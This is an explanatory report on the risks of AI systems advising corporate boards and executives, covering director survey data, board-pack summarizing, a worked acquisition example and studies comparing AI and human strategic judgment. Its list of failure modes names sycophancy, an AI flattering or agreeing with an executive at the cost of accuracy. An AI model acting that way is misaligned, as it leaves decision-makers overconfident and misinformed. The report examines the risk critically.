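# Risks of AI Systems Advising Corporate Boards and Executives

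## What do boards decide, and where does AI advice enter?

A board of directors oversees a company, appoints its chief executive and makes its largest decisions. Directors take advice from executives, lawyers, bankers and consultants, and many now also consult large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* reports that 82 percent of 104 surveyed directors of US public companies had used generative AI in board work during the previous six months. An AI adviser is any AI system whose output informs a decision that people formally make, even if those people don't know it played a part.

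Under the OECD's principles of corporate governance, a board guides strategy, reviews budgets, oversees large acquisitions, and chooses the chief executive and replaces one who fails. It also monitors executive pay, the accounts and the company's main risks. Management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, runs the company day to day. Some countries put executives and outsiders on a single board, while others have a supervisory board that oversees a management board of executives. Under either structure, executives who use AI tools are usually preparing proposals, and directors who use them should be looking for flaws in those proposals.

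Directors do this with little time and second-hand information. A non-executive director is a part-time board member who is not an employee and whose job is to question management. Many sit on several boards, and a board may meet only four to six times a year, according to *AI use by directors and boards*, a guide from the Australian Institute of Company Directors. Before each meeting they receive the board papers, a confidential pack that Joe Longo, as chair of Australia's corporate regulator, put at 200 to 900 pages. Management writes most of it, so directors get most of their evidence from the people they supervise. The gap between what management knows and what the board knows, called information asymmetry, comes up in most of the debate about AI in boardrooms.

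Part of that gap is deliberate. A board that sees every operational detail tends to start running the company, so the AICD advises boards to preserve some of the asymmetry. Boards have traditionally narrowed the rest through site visits, direct access to people such as the internal auditor, and outside advice at the company's expense. AI is a much cheaper way to do this. In *How AI Could Reshape the Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) expect AI to narrow the gap, but warn that it may also blur the line between governing and managing.

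### How a model writes a summary

A language model learns to predict what text is likely to come next, and further training turns it into an assistant. When a director gives it a board paper and asks for a summary or recommendation, it writes a likely response one word or part of a word at a time, based on the paper, the request and what it has written so far. Newer models often work through intermediate reasoning first, and some products check the answer against the documents, which helps with accuracy. But the model's fluency comes from learning the language, so its false sentences read as smoothly as its true ones.

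Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give two reasons why models invent facts. First, some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Second, developers rank models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score. Models now differ a great deal in how often they invent answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how many it answers wrongly, rather than answering in part or admitting that it doesn't know. The lowest rate is 4 percent, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models.

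AI models invent fewer answers when they are given the relevant documents, but they still invent some. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) asked 35 freely downloadable models about people and details that did not appear in the files they had received, so any specific answer was invented. With short files, the best model invented an answer 1.19 percent of the time. At 200,000 tokens (roughly 150,000 words, or a board pack of some 300 to 400 pages), all eleven models that could take that much text did so more than 10 percent of the time. Roig works for an AI vendor. A director asking ordinary questions of a current model should get better results, because the study used trick questions and models from 2025 or earlier. The increase with length is the most relevant finding for board packs.

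Omissions are harder to catch, because a missing fact leaves no sentence to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, built 80 pairs of meeting summaries that differed in that one summary lacked a single reason, qualification or figure. They tested existing checkers, all of which judge the summary's text, and the best one rated the incomplete summary as more suspect about 64 percent of the time, where chance would give 50. In medicine, Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, report that omission is now the most common failure evaluations find in AI summaries of patient records. Patient records differ from board papers, but both are long and repetitive, and a single line in either can matter more than the pages around it. A summary can also keep the facts but shift the emphasis, an effect that *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) set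 out to measure.

### From summary to vote

Summarizing board papers is the mildest use of an AI adviser. Board portals, the software through which directors receive their papers, now offer automatic summaries, and other tools turn the papers into a podcast. Answering questions comes next. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on 2024 interviews with more than 50 senior board members, describes a Swiss chair who runs the board materials through ChatGPT to get questions and options for discussion. The Real Estate Institute of New South Wales goes further by keeping a chatbot named Alice on an iPad in its board meetings. Alice answers from the institute's own papers and rules, and asks permission before using other sources.

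Advice on a particular deal carries more weight. An Austrian chair in the INSEAD interviews asked a model to simulate scenarios for a proposed acquisition, which helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. Management has included scenario analysis in its proposals ever since. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director at an acquisitive company who asks the AI to argue against every deal, and a chief executive who has it play an activist investor, who buys shares to force changes. Some executives rehearse difficult meetings with digital replicas of their colleagues.

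Some boards also use AI systems during meetings. Most of these systems record and transcribe, a practice common enough that the UK's governance institute issued guidance on managing meeting information in November 2026, as Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026) describes. A few systems take part in the discussion. International Holding Company, in the United Arab Emirates, appointed a non-voting "observer" named Aiden Insight in 2024, and its contributions go into the minutes. Women for Election, an Australian organization, used a model as a live participant in a board strategy day. The model found patterns that people had overlooked, but it disrupted the conversation unless the facilitator built in pauses, and the directors found its voice distracting. A very few boards have given a system a vote, as Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund did in 2025 despite the view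 of the country's financial regulator that this breaks national law.

This ordering is rough. Alice has a place in the boardroom but, by the institute's own account, does not yet contribute much. A one-page summary that half the directors read instead of the papers could easily influence a decision more than Alice does.

### Three routes into the boardroom

The first route is a director's private chatbot, usually a consumer tool (a publicly available AI service outside the company's agreements and controls). AICD's *Using AI on board papers* reports that Australian directors already use Claude and Copilot to sort through board packs, make sense of the financials and draft questions, often before any policy exists. The rest of the board sees neither the prompts nor the answers, so they can't tell whether a director's sharp question came from industry experience or from the chatbot.

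A tool that the company provides is safer for confidential material because the company can set the contract terms and limit who has access. The company can also load the board's past papers into it. But one chair asked the INSEAD researchers how AI can make a board more independent of management if it has learned only from management's data. Cooper and Morrison (2026) found in *How boards are using AI today* that nearly half of public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and a director without an approved tool has an obvious reason to use a private one.

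AI-generated text also reaches boards unmarked, inside management papers and consultants' reports. The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that company secretaries, who organize board meetings and papers, use AI to summarize long papers. *AI in Corporate Reporting* (2026), by the UK accounting regulator, the FRC, found that many people who prepare UK companies' annual reports have adopted generative AI or are piloting it. *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026), which draws on 16 roundtables with UK governance staff, describes informal AI use below board level as widespread and hard to monitor. Participants warned that AI text can "sound great from top to bottom" and still contain fabrications. A director who has never used a chatbot may therefore be taking AI advice through these documents, which a rule about directors' own chatbot use would not cover.

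### One acquisition, from the deal team to the vote

Suppose that Harrow Pumps, an invented manufacturer, is thinking of buying Binh Valve, an equally invented supplier in Vietnam. One customer buys 38 percent of Binh's output, and its contract lets it cancel if Binh changes hands. AI output could change what people see at each of these points:

1. Harrow's deal team, the staff who look for companies to buy, asks a model to rank thirty possible targets. The board will see the winner. It will probably never hear why the other twenty-nine dropped out.
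2. Binh opens its contracts and accounts to inspection. The team and its lawyers run several thousand documents through an AI tool and ask for unusual terms. The customer's right to cancel may top the list, or come fortieth, or not appear.
3. A consulting firm reports on the market. One of its analysts took a growth forecast of 9 percent from a chatbot, and the report prints it in the same table as the official statistics.
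4. Harrow's chief executive talks the deal over with a chatbot for a fortnight. If the answers flatter the idea, she becomes surer than the evidence allows. She may also skip the call she would once have made to a director who used to run a factory in Hanoi.
5. Management condenses all this into a fourteen-page paper, with AI writing the first draft. The customer's right to cancel becomes "subject to customary consents". The company secretary adds a one-page AI summary, and the consents disappear as well.
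6. Eight non-executives receive the pack. Two read all of it, three read the summary, and three upload the pack to chatbots and ask what should worry them. If the contract is in an appendix, a good tool may well find it.
7. At the meeting someone asks the board's own AI tool how competitors would respond. The AICD recommends hearing from directors before anyone prompts such a tool, because discussion tends to anchor on its answer.
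8. The board votes, and software drafts the minutes. If the draft leaves out one director's doubts about the big customer, and nobody restores them, a court may later conclude that no one raised the subject.

People can check AI advice only against the documents they have. A director who compares her chatbot's summary with the board pack will catch the chatbot's mistakes, but not those that the deal team's or the consultants' tools made weeks earlier. If a contract was left out of the pack, a tool that reads only the pack cannot find it.

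Long before AI, people dropped inconvenient qualifications as they summarized information for the board, sometimes on purpose. AI adds more rounds of summarizing and makes each summary more uniformly polished. It also gives directors an easy way to get a second reading of the whole board pack, which they rarely had before. The AICD's guide gives a hypothetical example in which a board-only model, loaded with old papers, finds that an earlier board considered a similar purchase in Asia before any of the current directors had joined. At Harrow, a finding like that might be more useful than the consultants' report.

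### How the advice can fail

The main ways it can go wrong are these:

- The output contains an invention, or hallucination, that reads like a fact.
- It omits something that would have changed the decision.
- Through sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the cost of accuracy, it leaves an executive overconfident.
- Directors accept it without enough checking, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias.
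- Directors, or whole companies, that consult the same model make the same mistake together, which is the danger of correlated judgment.
- Someone with an interest in the outcome slants the advice, and the board does not know.
- A chief executive with an AI adviser needs the board's advice less and so shares less with it, a result that *Artificial intelligence in the boardroom* derives from an economic model.
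- Directors with their own analysis drift into running the company, an overreach that the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Using AI in the Boardroom* lists among the key risks.
- Confidential papers leave the company's control, and legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers for legal advice out of an opponent's hands, may go with them, as the law firm behind Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) warns.
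- The decision turns out badly and nobody can establish whose judgment it was.

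## How many directors and executives use AI, and for what?

In surveys from 2026, the share of directors who use AI for board work ranges from 40 percent, reported by the audit and consulting firm PwC, to 92 percent, reported by OnBoard (2026), which sells board software. Corporate Board Member and the Diligent Institute, whose parent company sells board portals, report 82 percent for US public companies. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) gives the September 2025 figure as 66 percent. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026) worked with Orgbrain, a Norwegian portal company, on *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*.

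Two other surveys covered different questions. For *Board use of AI* (2026), Deloitte surveyed members of the Society for Corporate Governance, mostly company secretaries and in-house lawyers. Pantelides (2026) reports a survey by Board Intelligence, which sells software to boards, in *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*.

| Survey | Who answered | When | Question | Result |
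|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolen | 104 directors of US public companies | Published June 2026 | Have you used generative AI in board work in the past six months? | 82% yes |
| OnBoard | 531 directors, executives and board staff | Closed 1 June 2026 | Have you used AI for board work in the past six months? | 92% of directors yes |
| Lang and colleagues | 777 Norwegian board members | January–February 2026 | How often do you use AI in board work? | 19% often, 38% occasionally, 16% experimenting |
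| PwC | Corporate directors | 2026 | Do you use AI in your oversight role? | 40% yes, up from 35% |
| Deloitte | Governance staff at 92 public and 14 private companies | March–April 2026 | Does your company support AI in board work? | 47% of public companies do not expressly support it |
| Pantelides | 405 non-executives, chief executives and finance chiefs in the UK, US, Nordics and Middle East | Published June 2026 | Has your board discussed which decisions to leave to people and which to AI? | 84% yes |

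### Why the figures are so far apart

Company secretaries know what AI use the company has approved, but they may not know what directors do on their own. When Deloitte asked whether directors had used AI to prepare for or run meetings, 71 percent of public-company respondents didn't know. At mid-sized companies, the figure was 85 percent. A director who runs the board papers through a chatbot at home counts as a user in Nolen's survey and most likely as a "don't know" in Deloitte's. Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest that the people who organize the meetings don't see much of the use. Some of the use that Deloitte's respondents did report may have been by staff rather than directors, since their comments point to staff who use AI to prepare board materials.

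The wording of the survey question matters nearly as much. Someone who asked ChatGPT to explain a currency hedge once in the past six months has used AI in board work during that period, but might not say that they use it "in their oversight role", PwC's phrase. The threshold for counting someone as a user also matters. In the Norwegian sample, the share of users is 19 percent if only frequent users count, and 73 percent if occasional users and experimenters are included.

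People who answer surveys about AI may use it more than those who don't. Lang and colleagues estimate that their invitation reached about 70,000 people, of whom 777 gave usable answers, and 57 percent of those respondents use AI every day. They call their result an upper bound on adoption, which seems right, and the same caution probably applies to the other surveys of directors. OnBoard's sample also includes many directors of nonprofits, where one person may be director, executive and administrator at once.

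Nolen's sample of 104 directors is small. Even if it were random, the margin of error on 82 percent would be about 7 points either way, though the rise from 66 percent would still look real. The finding that risk committee members use AI more than other directors is less reliable, because that group may be only 19 people. All the percentages given for them (37, 53, 63, 68 and 79) match fractions of 19, rounded to the nearest percent.

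Diligent, OnBoard, Board Intelligence and Orgbrain all sell software to boards, and findings of high AI use with weak controls help them sell it. OnBoard's report ends with a pitch for its own AI product. It also stretches a figure. It first gives 60 percent as the share of directors whose boards have no formal AI policy, but its recommendations use 60 percent as the share of boards with "no record of which tools" directors use.

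OnBoard also says there is a more than 90 percent chance that several members of a reader's board ran the board papers through a consumer AI tool in the past ninety days. Judging by its data, about half of directors summarized documents with AI, but that figure covers six months and tools of any kind. On a board of eight whose members act independently, the chance that at least two did so would be 96 percent. If only half of those directors used consumer tools, the chance would fall to 63 percent, and it would be lower still over ninety days.

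The Board Intelligence figure got larger as it was repeated. *AI in the Boardroom* (Chandler, 2026) reports that 98 percent of companies have discussed whether to involve AI in boardroom decisions. That total consists of 49 percent whose boards are reviewing which decisions to delegate, 34 percent that have talked about it without proposing changes, and 15 percent that have left the matter to management. None of these answers means that a board uses AI. In the same survey, 98 percent also said their boards discuss quantum computing in some form, so it evidently takes little for a topic to count as discussed.

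Still, the direction of change does not depend on the software sellers. PwC found a rise too, although only of five points.

### Mostly preparation

The most common use of AI in Nolen's survey was learning about unfamiliar technical topics, according to *AI*, Morrison's summary for the Society for Corporate Governance. About 45 percent of directors had used AI to prepare for discussions or to compare the company with its peers, and about 30 percent had used it to summarize board papers. OnBoard reports a higher figure for summarizing, 54 percent, but only among directors who already use AI. Of the commercial directors in that group, 62 percent use it for summarizing and 46 percent for research and data analysis.

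In Norway, users most often turned to AI for drafting communications (43 percent), reading ahead and summarizing (40 percent), and taking notes (39 percent). Fewer used it for risk assessment (20 percent) or strategic scenarios (19 percent). Among governance staff surveyed by Deloitte, only 8 percent knew of AI being used in risk oversight, and 8 percent in scenario planning or stress tests.

Directors mainly use AI to prepare for meetings, and a smaller group uses it for strategy and risk. If one in five directors who use AI consults it about risk, many boards of eight or ten will have at least one member who does.

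It is hard to tell whether directors are shifting their use of AI toward more important tasks. In an earlier survey by Diligent, 39 percent used AI for "intelligence summarization" and 17 percent used it to screen acquisitions. The newer figure for summarizing board papers is lower even though overall use rose, probably because the surveys offered different lists of options.

### Private tools and thin policies

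Forty-nine percent of Nolen's directors had heard of board members using consumer tools for board work. According to Morrison's summary, 37 percent cited AI tools supplied by the company and 24 percent cited AI built into the board portal. In Norway, 82 percent of board members who used AI used public services such as ChatGPT, 43 percent paid for their own subscription, and 18 percent had an enterprise plan. OnBoard finds ChatGPT (58 percent) and Microsoft Copilot (53 percent) far ahead of other tools, and treats both as consumer products. But Microsoft also sells Copilot to companies under their own contracts, so using it doesn't necessarily mean a director is working outside the company's controls.

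It is less clear what directors enter into these tools. In Nolen's survey, 96 percent of directors knew of no case in which anyone had entered board materials into a tool outside the approved environment. This is hard to reconcile with the 30 percent who had used AI to summarize such materials and the 54 percent whose companies gave no guidance, since a company without guidance may have no approved environment. Perhaps most directors use consumer tools only for general research, or perhaps they don't tell each other when they enter board materials.

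The Norwegian survey asked people about their own behavior, and more of them admitted to sharing information with AI tools. Eighteen percent said they actively share financial information, and 17 percent share strategic information. Among those who pay for their own subscription, 46 percent shared strategic information, compared with 18 percent of those on free plans, though these figures seem to include occasional sharing. People who pay presumably use the tools for more serious work, without the contract terms that a company would negotiate.

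On policy the surveys come closer together:

- Of Nolen's directors, 54 percent reported no guidance. Morrison gives the rest as 24 percent under a company-wide policy that covers directors, 15 percent with an informal policy and 6 percent with a formal one for the board.
- Deloitte found no board-specific policy, guidance or practice at 51 percent of public companies.
- OnBoard's respondents reported no policy at 38 percent of boards and a draft in progress at 25 percent. Another 19 percent had basic guidelines, 12 percent had a formal policy that directors had received, and 6 percent enforced one with signatures and reviews.
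- In Norway, 57 percent had no formal guidelines, 24 percent had discussed them without adopting any, and 14 percent had clear ones.

OnBoard adds that boards with policies are more effective, though by their own rating.

Deloitte's survey found that company rules on directors' AI use cover confidentiality much more often than accuracy. Twenty-eight percent of public companies give directors guidance on security, confidentiality or privilege, and 26 percent cover acceptable use, including which tools are allowed. Only 8 percent tell directors to review AI output or check its sources. A third of companies have no measures against unapproved tools. Six percent monitor company devices or accounts, which would not detect a director using an unapproved tool on a personal phone.

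### Chief executives and their colleagues

The evidence on executives is better, because central banks collected much of it. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the US and British surveys, the organizers recruited participants by telephone to confirm their identities and did not pay them. These precautions help guard against impostors, who made up over 80 percent of respondents in some paid online surveys of specialized groups, according to research the paper cites.

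Of the executives, 28 percent said they do not personally use AI in a typical week, 41 percent said they use it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours, and 7 percent for more than five. The average is about an hour and a half, and chief executives use AI more than finance chiefs do. In Britain the share of non-users fell from 45 to 25 percent in less than a year, so use in late 2026 is probably higher than these figures.

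The survey's British panel includes firms with as few as ten employees, and its German panel includes firms with only one, so few of the respondents will answer to the kind of board that Deloitte or PwC studies. The survey also doesn't show what executives use AI for, so an hour and a half could be spent on a week's emails or on one long conversation about whether to buy a competitor.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on usage records rather than people's recollections. The records come from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that organizations buy and manage centrally. The researchers all work for OpenAI, two of them as contractors. Six months after adoption, executives made up about 10 percent of weekly users at the average firm, and they sent fewer messages than their colleagues. Software sorted the messages by task, and executives leaned more than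 others toward overviews of a topic, facts and figures, legal questions, and finance or tax.

That looks like someone briefing themselves before a decision, which is close to what directors report. But the records do not show what share of executives use the product, because the researchers had no count of those who don't. The records also leave out personal accounts, which a chief executive might well prefer for a delicate question about the board.

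### The Lloyds boardroom agent

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board, according to Birchall. Board Intelligence supplied the agent, which works with confidential material. In *Lloyds Trials AI “Boardroom Bot” in FTSE First*, Quinn describes a controlled environment with strict access limits. Board Intelligence has trained the agent to help with cybersecurity, sustainability, financial analysis and acquisitions. Executives and directors also use it to look for bias in their decisions.

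Lloyds has described its use of AI more modestly than the headlines have. Its corporate governance director, Nicola Putland, told Retail Banker International that the bank was "trialling AI tools" to prepare better for discussions, through faster analysis and a wider range of perspectives. For now, the users are mainly executives preparing for meetings. Pippa Begg, chief executive of Board Intelligence, calls this "step one" and has bolder ideas. Begg imagines directors with laptops and an AI that interrupts to warn them of a trap, and has also suggested that the system could assess executives' performance. Begg would not give AI a legal vote, although Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund has done so.

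The bank itself describes Britain's best-known boardroom agent as a trial of a preparation tool. If executives remain its main users, it may help management polish its case to the board more than it helps non-executives question that case. The published accounts give no example of a paper, question or decision that the tool changed.

### Did AI change a decision?

The surveys have the same gap, since none asked directors to name a decision that AI had changed or to say whether the result was better. The closest evidence is what users think they gain. In Norway, 79 percent of users reported that AI saved them time in preparation, 36 percent that it improved their strategic thinking, and 30 percent that it helped them ask questions in meetings. OnBoard's respondents were less positive, with 21 percent saying that AI had improved the quality and depth of the board's insights and 7 percent that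 it had strengthened risk identification and oversight.

Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall about a director who has started asking questions that they never would have asked before. Better questions could change decisions, but a director may get a good answer and vote as they would have anyway. Directors may also not notice AI's influence, since one who reads an AI summary may later mistake its main concern for their own idea.

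The surveys also did not show how often directors read the papers as well as the summary, or how much of the material they receive from management was already written by AI. Finding out what AI changes would require a different kind of study, in which directors write down their view of a proposal before and after they consult the tool.

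## How good is AI advice on strategy compared with human judgment?

One argument for AI advice is that directors have little time to read board papers, and the proposals in them may contain only one option. A language model can read all the papers in minutes, argue for and against a proposal, and redo the analysis with different assumptions, such as a new oil price. In Stern's *Aye, robot* (2026), Stanislav Shekshnia, who studies boards at the business school INSEAD, says directors have wanted to do scenario planning for years but lacked the time and the capability.

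Human judgment can also be unreliable. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) cites research in which seasoned experts often predicted no better than chance and the same person often gave different answers to the same question. So it isn't enough to show that a model makes mistakes. It is more useful to compare them with the mistakes directors make, including when they are tired.

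### An AI board against six human ones

Shekshnia and Valery Yakubovich, of the Wharton School, led an experiment in which six boards of executives and one board of chatbots discussed the same business case from the same agenda. INSEAD's summary, *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, describes the AI board as a group of agents that followed standard board procedure and talked to one another without human help. Independent human experts and AI assessors scored every board on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decision was, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of process, depth of discussion and the chair's performance.

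The AI board did better than the human boards on almost all of them. According to the assessors, the human boards kept returning to options without choosing one, made little use of the papers and rarely turned strategy into targets. The AI board quoted figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies and set out next steps. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal parts of board work.

The eight criteria didn't include whether the decisions were right, and nobody could check because no company carried them out. Several of the criteria reward things chatbots do by default, such as quoting the source, sharing out the speaking time and ending with a tidy resolution. The study also had only one AI board and one case. INSEAD has a commercial interest too, since INSEAD Knowledge advertises the school's "AI for Boards" course under an article on how AI will make boards more effective.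 The finding about preparation is still easy to believe, because chatbots don't skip the reading as people do. This matters because a board that hasn't read the papers is in a poor position to question management.

### Running a simulated company

Simulations show the consequences of strategic decisions. In an early example from 2024, GPT-4o ran a simulated car company and beat human players on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable events, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024). heise online's *AI as boss* adds that the researchers compared GPT-4o with only the best two students and the best two managers.

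*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) reports a much larger test of 34 models on Back Bay Battery, a business school simulation in which the player manages a battery maker for eight years. At the start, an established battery brings in about 80 percent of revenue and a newer technology the rest. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides up a research budget that is never large enough. Around the fourth year, foreign competition hurts the established business whatever the player does. The new technology pays off only after several years of steady funding, but a player who spends too much on it too early runs out of cash. Large losses or badly wrong sales forecasts get the player fired.

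Teaching notes about the simulation might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers rewrote the briefing and renamed the company, its products and its customers. Four of the six models they checked could explain how to win the original simulation, but none could give useful advice about the disguised version. The overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue in the last year. The researchers compared the models' results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

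Early models such as GPT-3.5 did far worse than the students. Several later ones, led by OpenAI's o3-mini from early 2025, beat the student average. But the newer GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below the students, even though they are stronger on most other tests. They earned good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one. GPT-5 explained one such choice by citing "long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements".

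This may not have been bad judgment. The instructions named no goal, and a model that assumed its goal was profit would lose most of the points tied to the new technology, which make up a third of the score. The students were taking a course on disruptive innovation, so they must have had a hint that the new technology would matter. Allen and McDonald therefore ran the test again with an instruction to emphasize the new technology. GPT-5 and similar models improved slightly but still scored below the best earlier results. Surprisingly, o3-mini, which had been the best player, now overspent on the new technology and was fired early. If one added instruction can make that much difference, a director's wording may matter as much as the choice of model.

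Csaszar and colleagues cite the study as showing that models outperform people in simulations, but their sentence leaves out the decline.

Excessive caution was also the most common failure in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026). In this test, the model played a chief executive who had to move money between business units after hearing from four executives who disagreed and who each had some private information. The researchers then scored the plan using fixed rules. The five models scored highest on obeying the constraints (79 to 93 out of 100) and lowest on matching the amount of money moved to the company's situation (58 to 70). The plan was too cautious in 21 of 65 runs.

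Other plans failed through mistakes that a human chief executive could also make. At a company short of cash, Claude 3.5 Haiku adopted the marketing chief's argument almost entirely and moved 21 percent of the portfolio, more than the finance chief considered safe. In another scenario, where a unit's market had just shrunk by 35 percent, the same model moved only 3 percent on the grounds that the unit still had long-term potential.

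This is weaker evidence than Allen and McDonald's. The models were small or old, each ran only once per scenario, and no people took the test. The researchers also decided in advance how bold a plan should be, drawing on consulting research that links larger reallocations to better company performance. Still, two quite different tests found a preference for caution. If current models share it, many companies could become cautious about the same things.

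### Predicting which ventures succeed

The designers of a simulation decide which strategies win. Csaszar and colleagues avoided this problem by asking about events that had not happened yet. In autumn 2025, they took 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and asked which would raise the most. All predictions were based on the same 500-word summaries, which left out project names and the amounts raised so far.

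About twenty models compared every pair of 30 projects twice, once in each order, which made 870 comparisons per model. A group of 346 managers, recruited online, divided the same comparisons among themselves. Three investors with MBA training ranked all the projects on paper, on camera and without any technology. The researchers put the predictions on record before the results came in.

| Who predicted | Rank correlation with the results (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | Pairs in the right order | Money raised by their top five picks, as a share of the best possible |
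|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |

The best model's lead over the managers is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063, just short of the usual threshold), and choosing the best of twenty models after seeing the results makes its advantage look larger. The paper's discussion also overstates the gap by giving the best human's share of correct pairs as about 60 percent, when the results show 67 percent. In a second batch of 26 projects, which only the models assessed, their scores fell slightly, though the strongest models mostly stayed strong.

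The managers could barely order the projects better than chance, yet their top five picks did about as well as those of the better models, as the last column of the table shows. Most of the money went to a handful of projects. By the paper's figures, the most successful one raised $481,926, roughly 41 percent of what the top five raised together, so any list without it had to score below 60 percent. Returns on acquisitions and large investments can be just as lopsided. With so few big winners in the sample, it is hard to tell whether picking them took skill or luck.

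When the researchers averaged the best investor's ranking with that of Gemini, the best model, the correlation fell to 0.67. The investor and the model did not discuss their rankings, but there is also some evidence on people who work with AI. Technology and Innovation Management, a division of the Academy of Management, summarizes an experiment in which managers who used AI to judge strategic options under time pressure considered more factors and felt more overloaded, but predicted no better. In another experiment, which Harvard Business Review published in 2025, executives who consulted ChatGPT about a share price predicted it less accurately than those who talked to colleagues. A model that predicts well alone may therefore do little to improve the predictions of people who consult it.

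### Forecasting contests

Forecasting contests cover a wider range of questions, and AI has improved at them very quickly. The forecasting site Metaculus sets a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs (bots) against a team of ten professional forecasters. A typical question is how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. A score of zero means the teams are level. The bots scored −20 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, over 99 questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they had reached −0.26 by summer 2026, and a gap that small could easily be luck.

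Individual professionals still have an edge. In summer, four of the ten ranked above every bot, down from nine in spring. But in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, considers language models close to the best human forecasters, after writing a year earlier that they couldn't compete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July, with the caveat that its human forecasts date from 2024.

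The bots in these contests are more elaborate than a director's chatbot. The spring winner ran several news searches in parallel and combined the results of repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered simpler bots, which each gave one model a standard prompt and some news. Only one of those, built on GPT-5.1, made the top twenty. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, far below the best ten. A director who types a question into a chatbot is probably using something closer to the simpler bots, although newer models and built-in search will have closed part of that gap.

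On part of ForecastBench, some forecasters can also see the current price on a prediction market, which already reflects many people's views. *The copier line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Boards don't have this help, since there is no market price for whether, for example, a confidential acquisition will work.

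### Choosing between proposals

Forecasting questions have clear answers within weeks or months, but boards more often choose between proposals whose merits people could still be arguing about in ten years. AI does poorly on the closest test of that skill, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which gave models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked them to choose between the two proposals in each pair. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and scored them again. The test kept 92 pairs on which the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for experienced humans.

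Sixty percent is weak evidence of skill, because someone flipping a coin 92 times would often score anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and it covers safety research rather than corporate strategy. But a board faces a similar choice between two plausible documents, with no known right answer. The results for business proposals are somewhat better. Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, had models and human experts rank two sets of 60 business models. Single AI evaluations, which are what a director gets by asking one chatbot once, were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many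 evaluations resembled the experts'.

Good writing can hide a weak idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had experts compare AI-written research proposals with papers that scientists published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. This is a problem for boards because a busy reader can judge a proposal's presentation more easily than its chance of success.

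### Due diligence

Due diligence, the inspection of a company before buying it, differs from strategy because it mostly involves questions with definite answers, such as who owns a patent, when a lease ends or whether a customer can cancel. AI should be very useful here because the files are too large for people to read closely and anyone can check an answer against them, although there is a danger that nobody will.

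Models differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. On Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall, where the lowest rate is 4 percent, the rate in autumn 2026 was 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11 percent for one version of Google's Gemini 4. These rates cover only the questions a model can't answer correctly, so a model that knows 70 answers out of 100 and guesses on 59 percent of the rest gives about 18 wrong answers. Giving a model the deal documents reduces guessing, but a diligence report also needs outside facts, such as the size of a market or a rival's record in court. A tool that doesn't look these up will supply them from memory.

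In the hypothetical Harrow Pumps deal, the consultants' growth forecast came from a chatbot. A figure like that can get through review because the model supplies a plausible reference with it, and the senior colleague reviewing the argument assumes someone else checked the footnotes. The figure then appears in the client's summary without its footnote.

A reviewer who opens every cited document will find a false citation, but finding a contract the report omitted means going through the documents it does not cite, which leaves the AI tool saving very little time.

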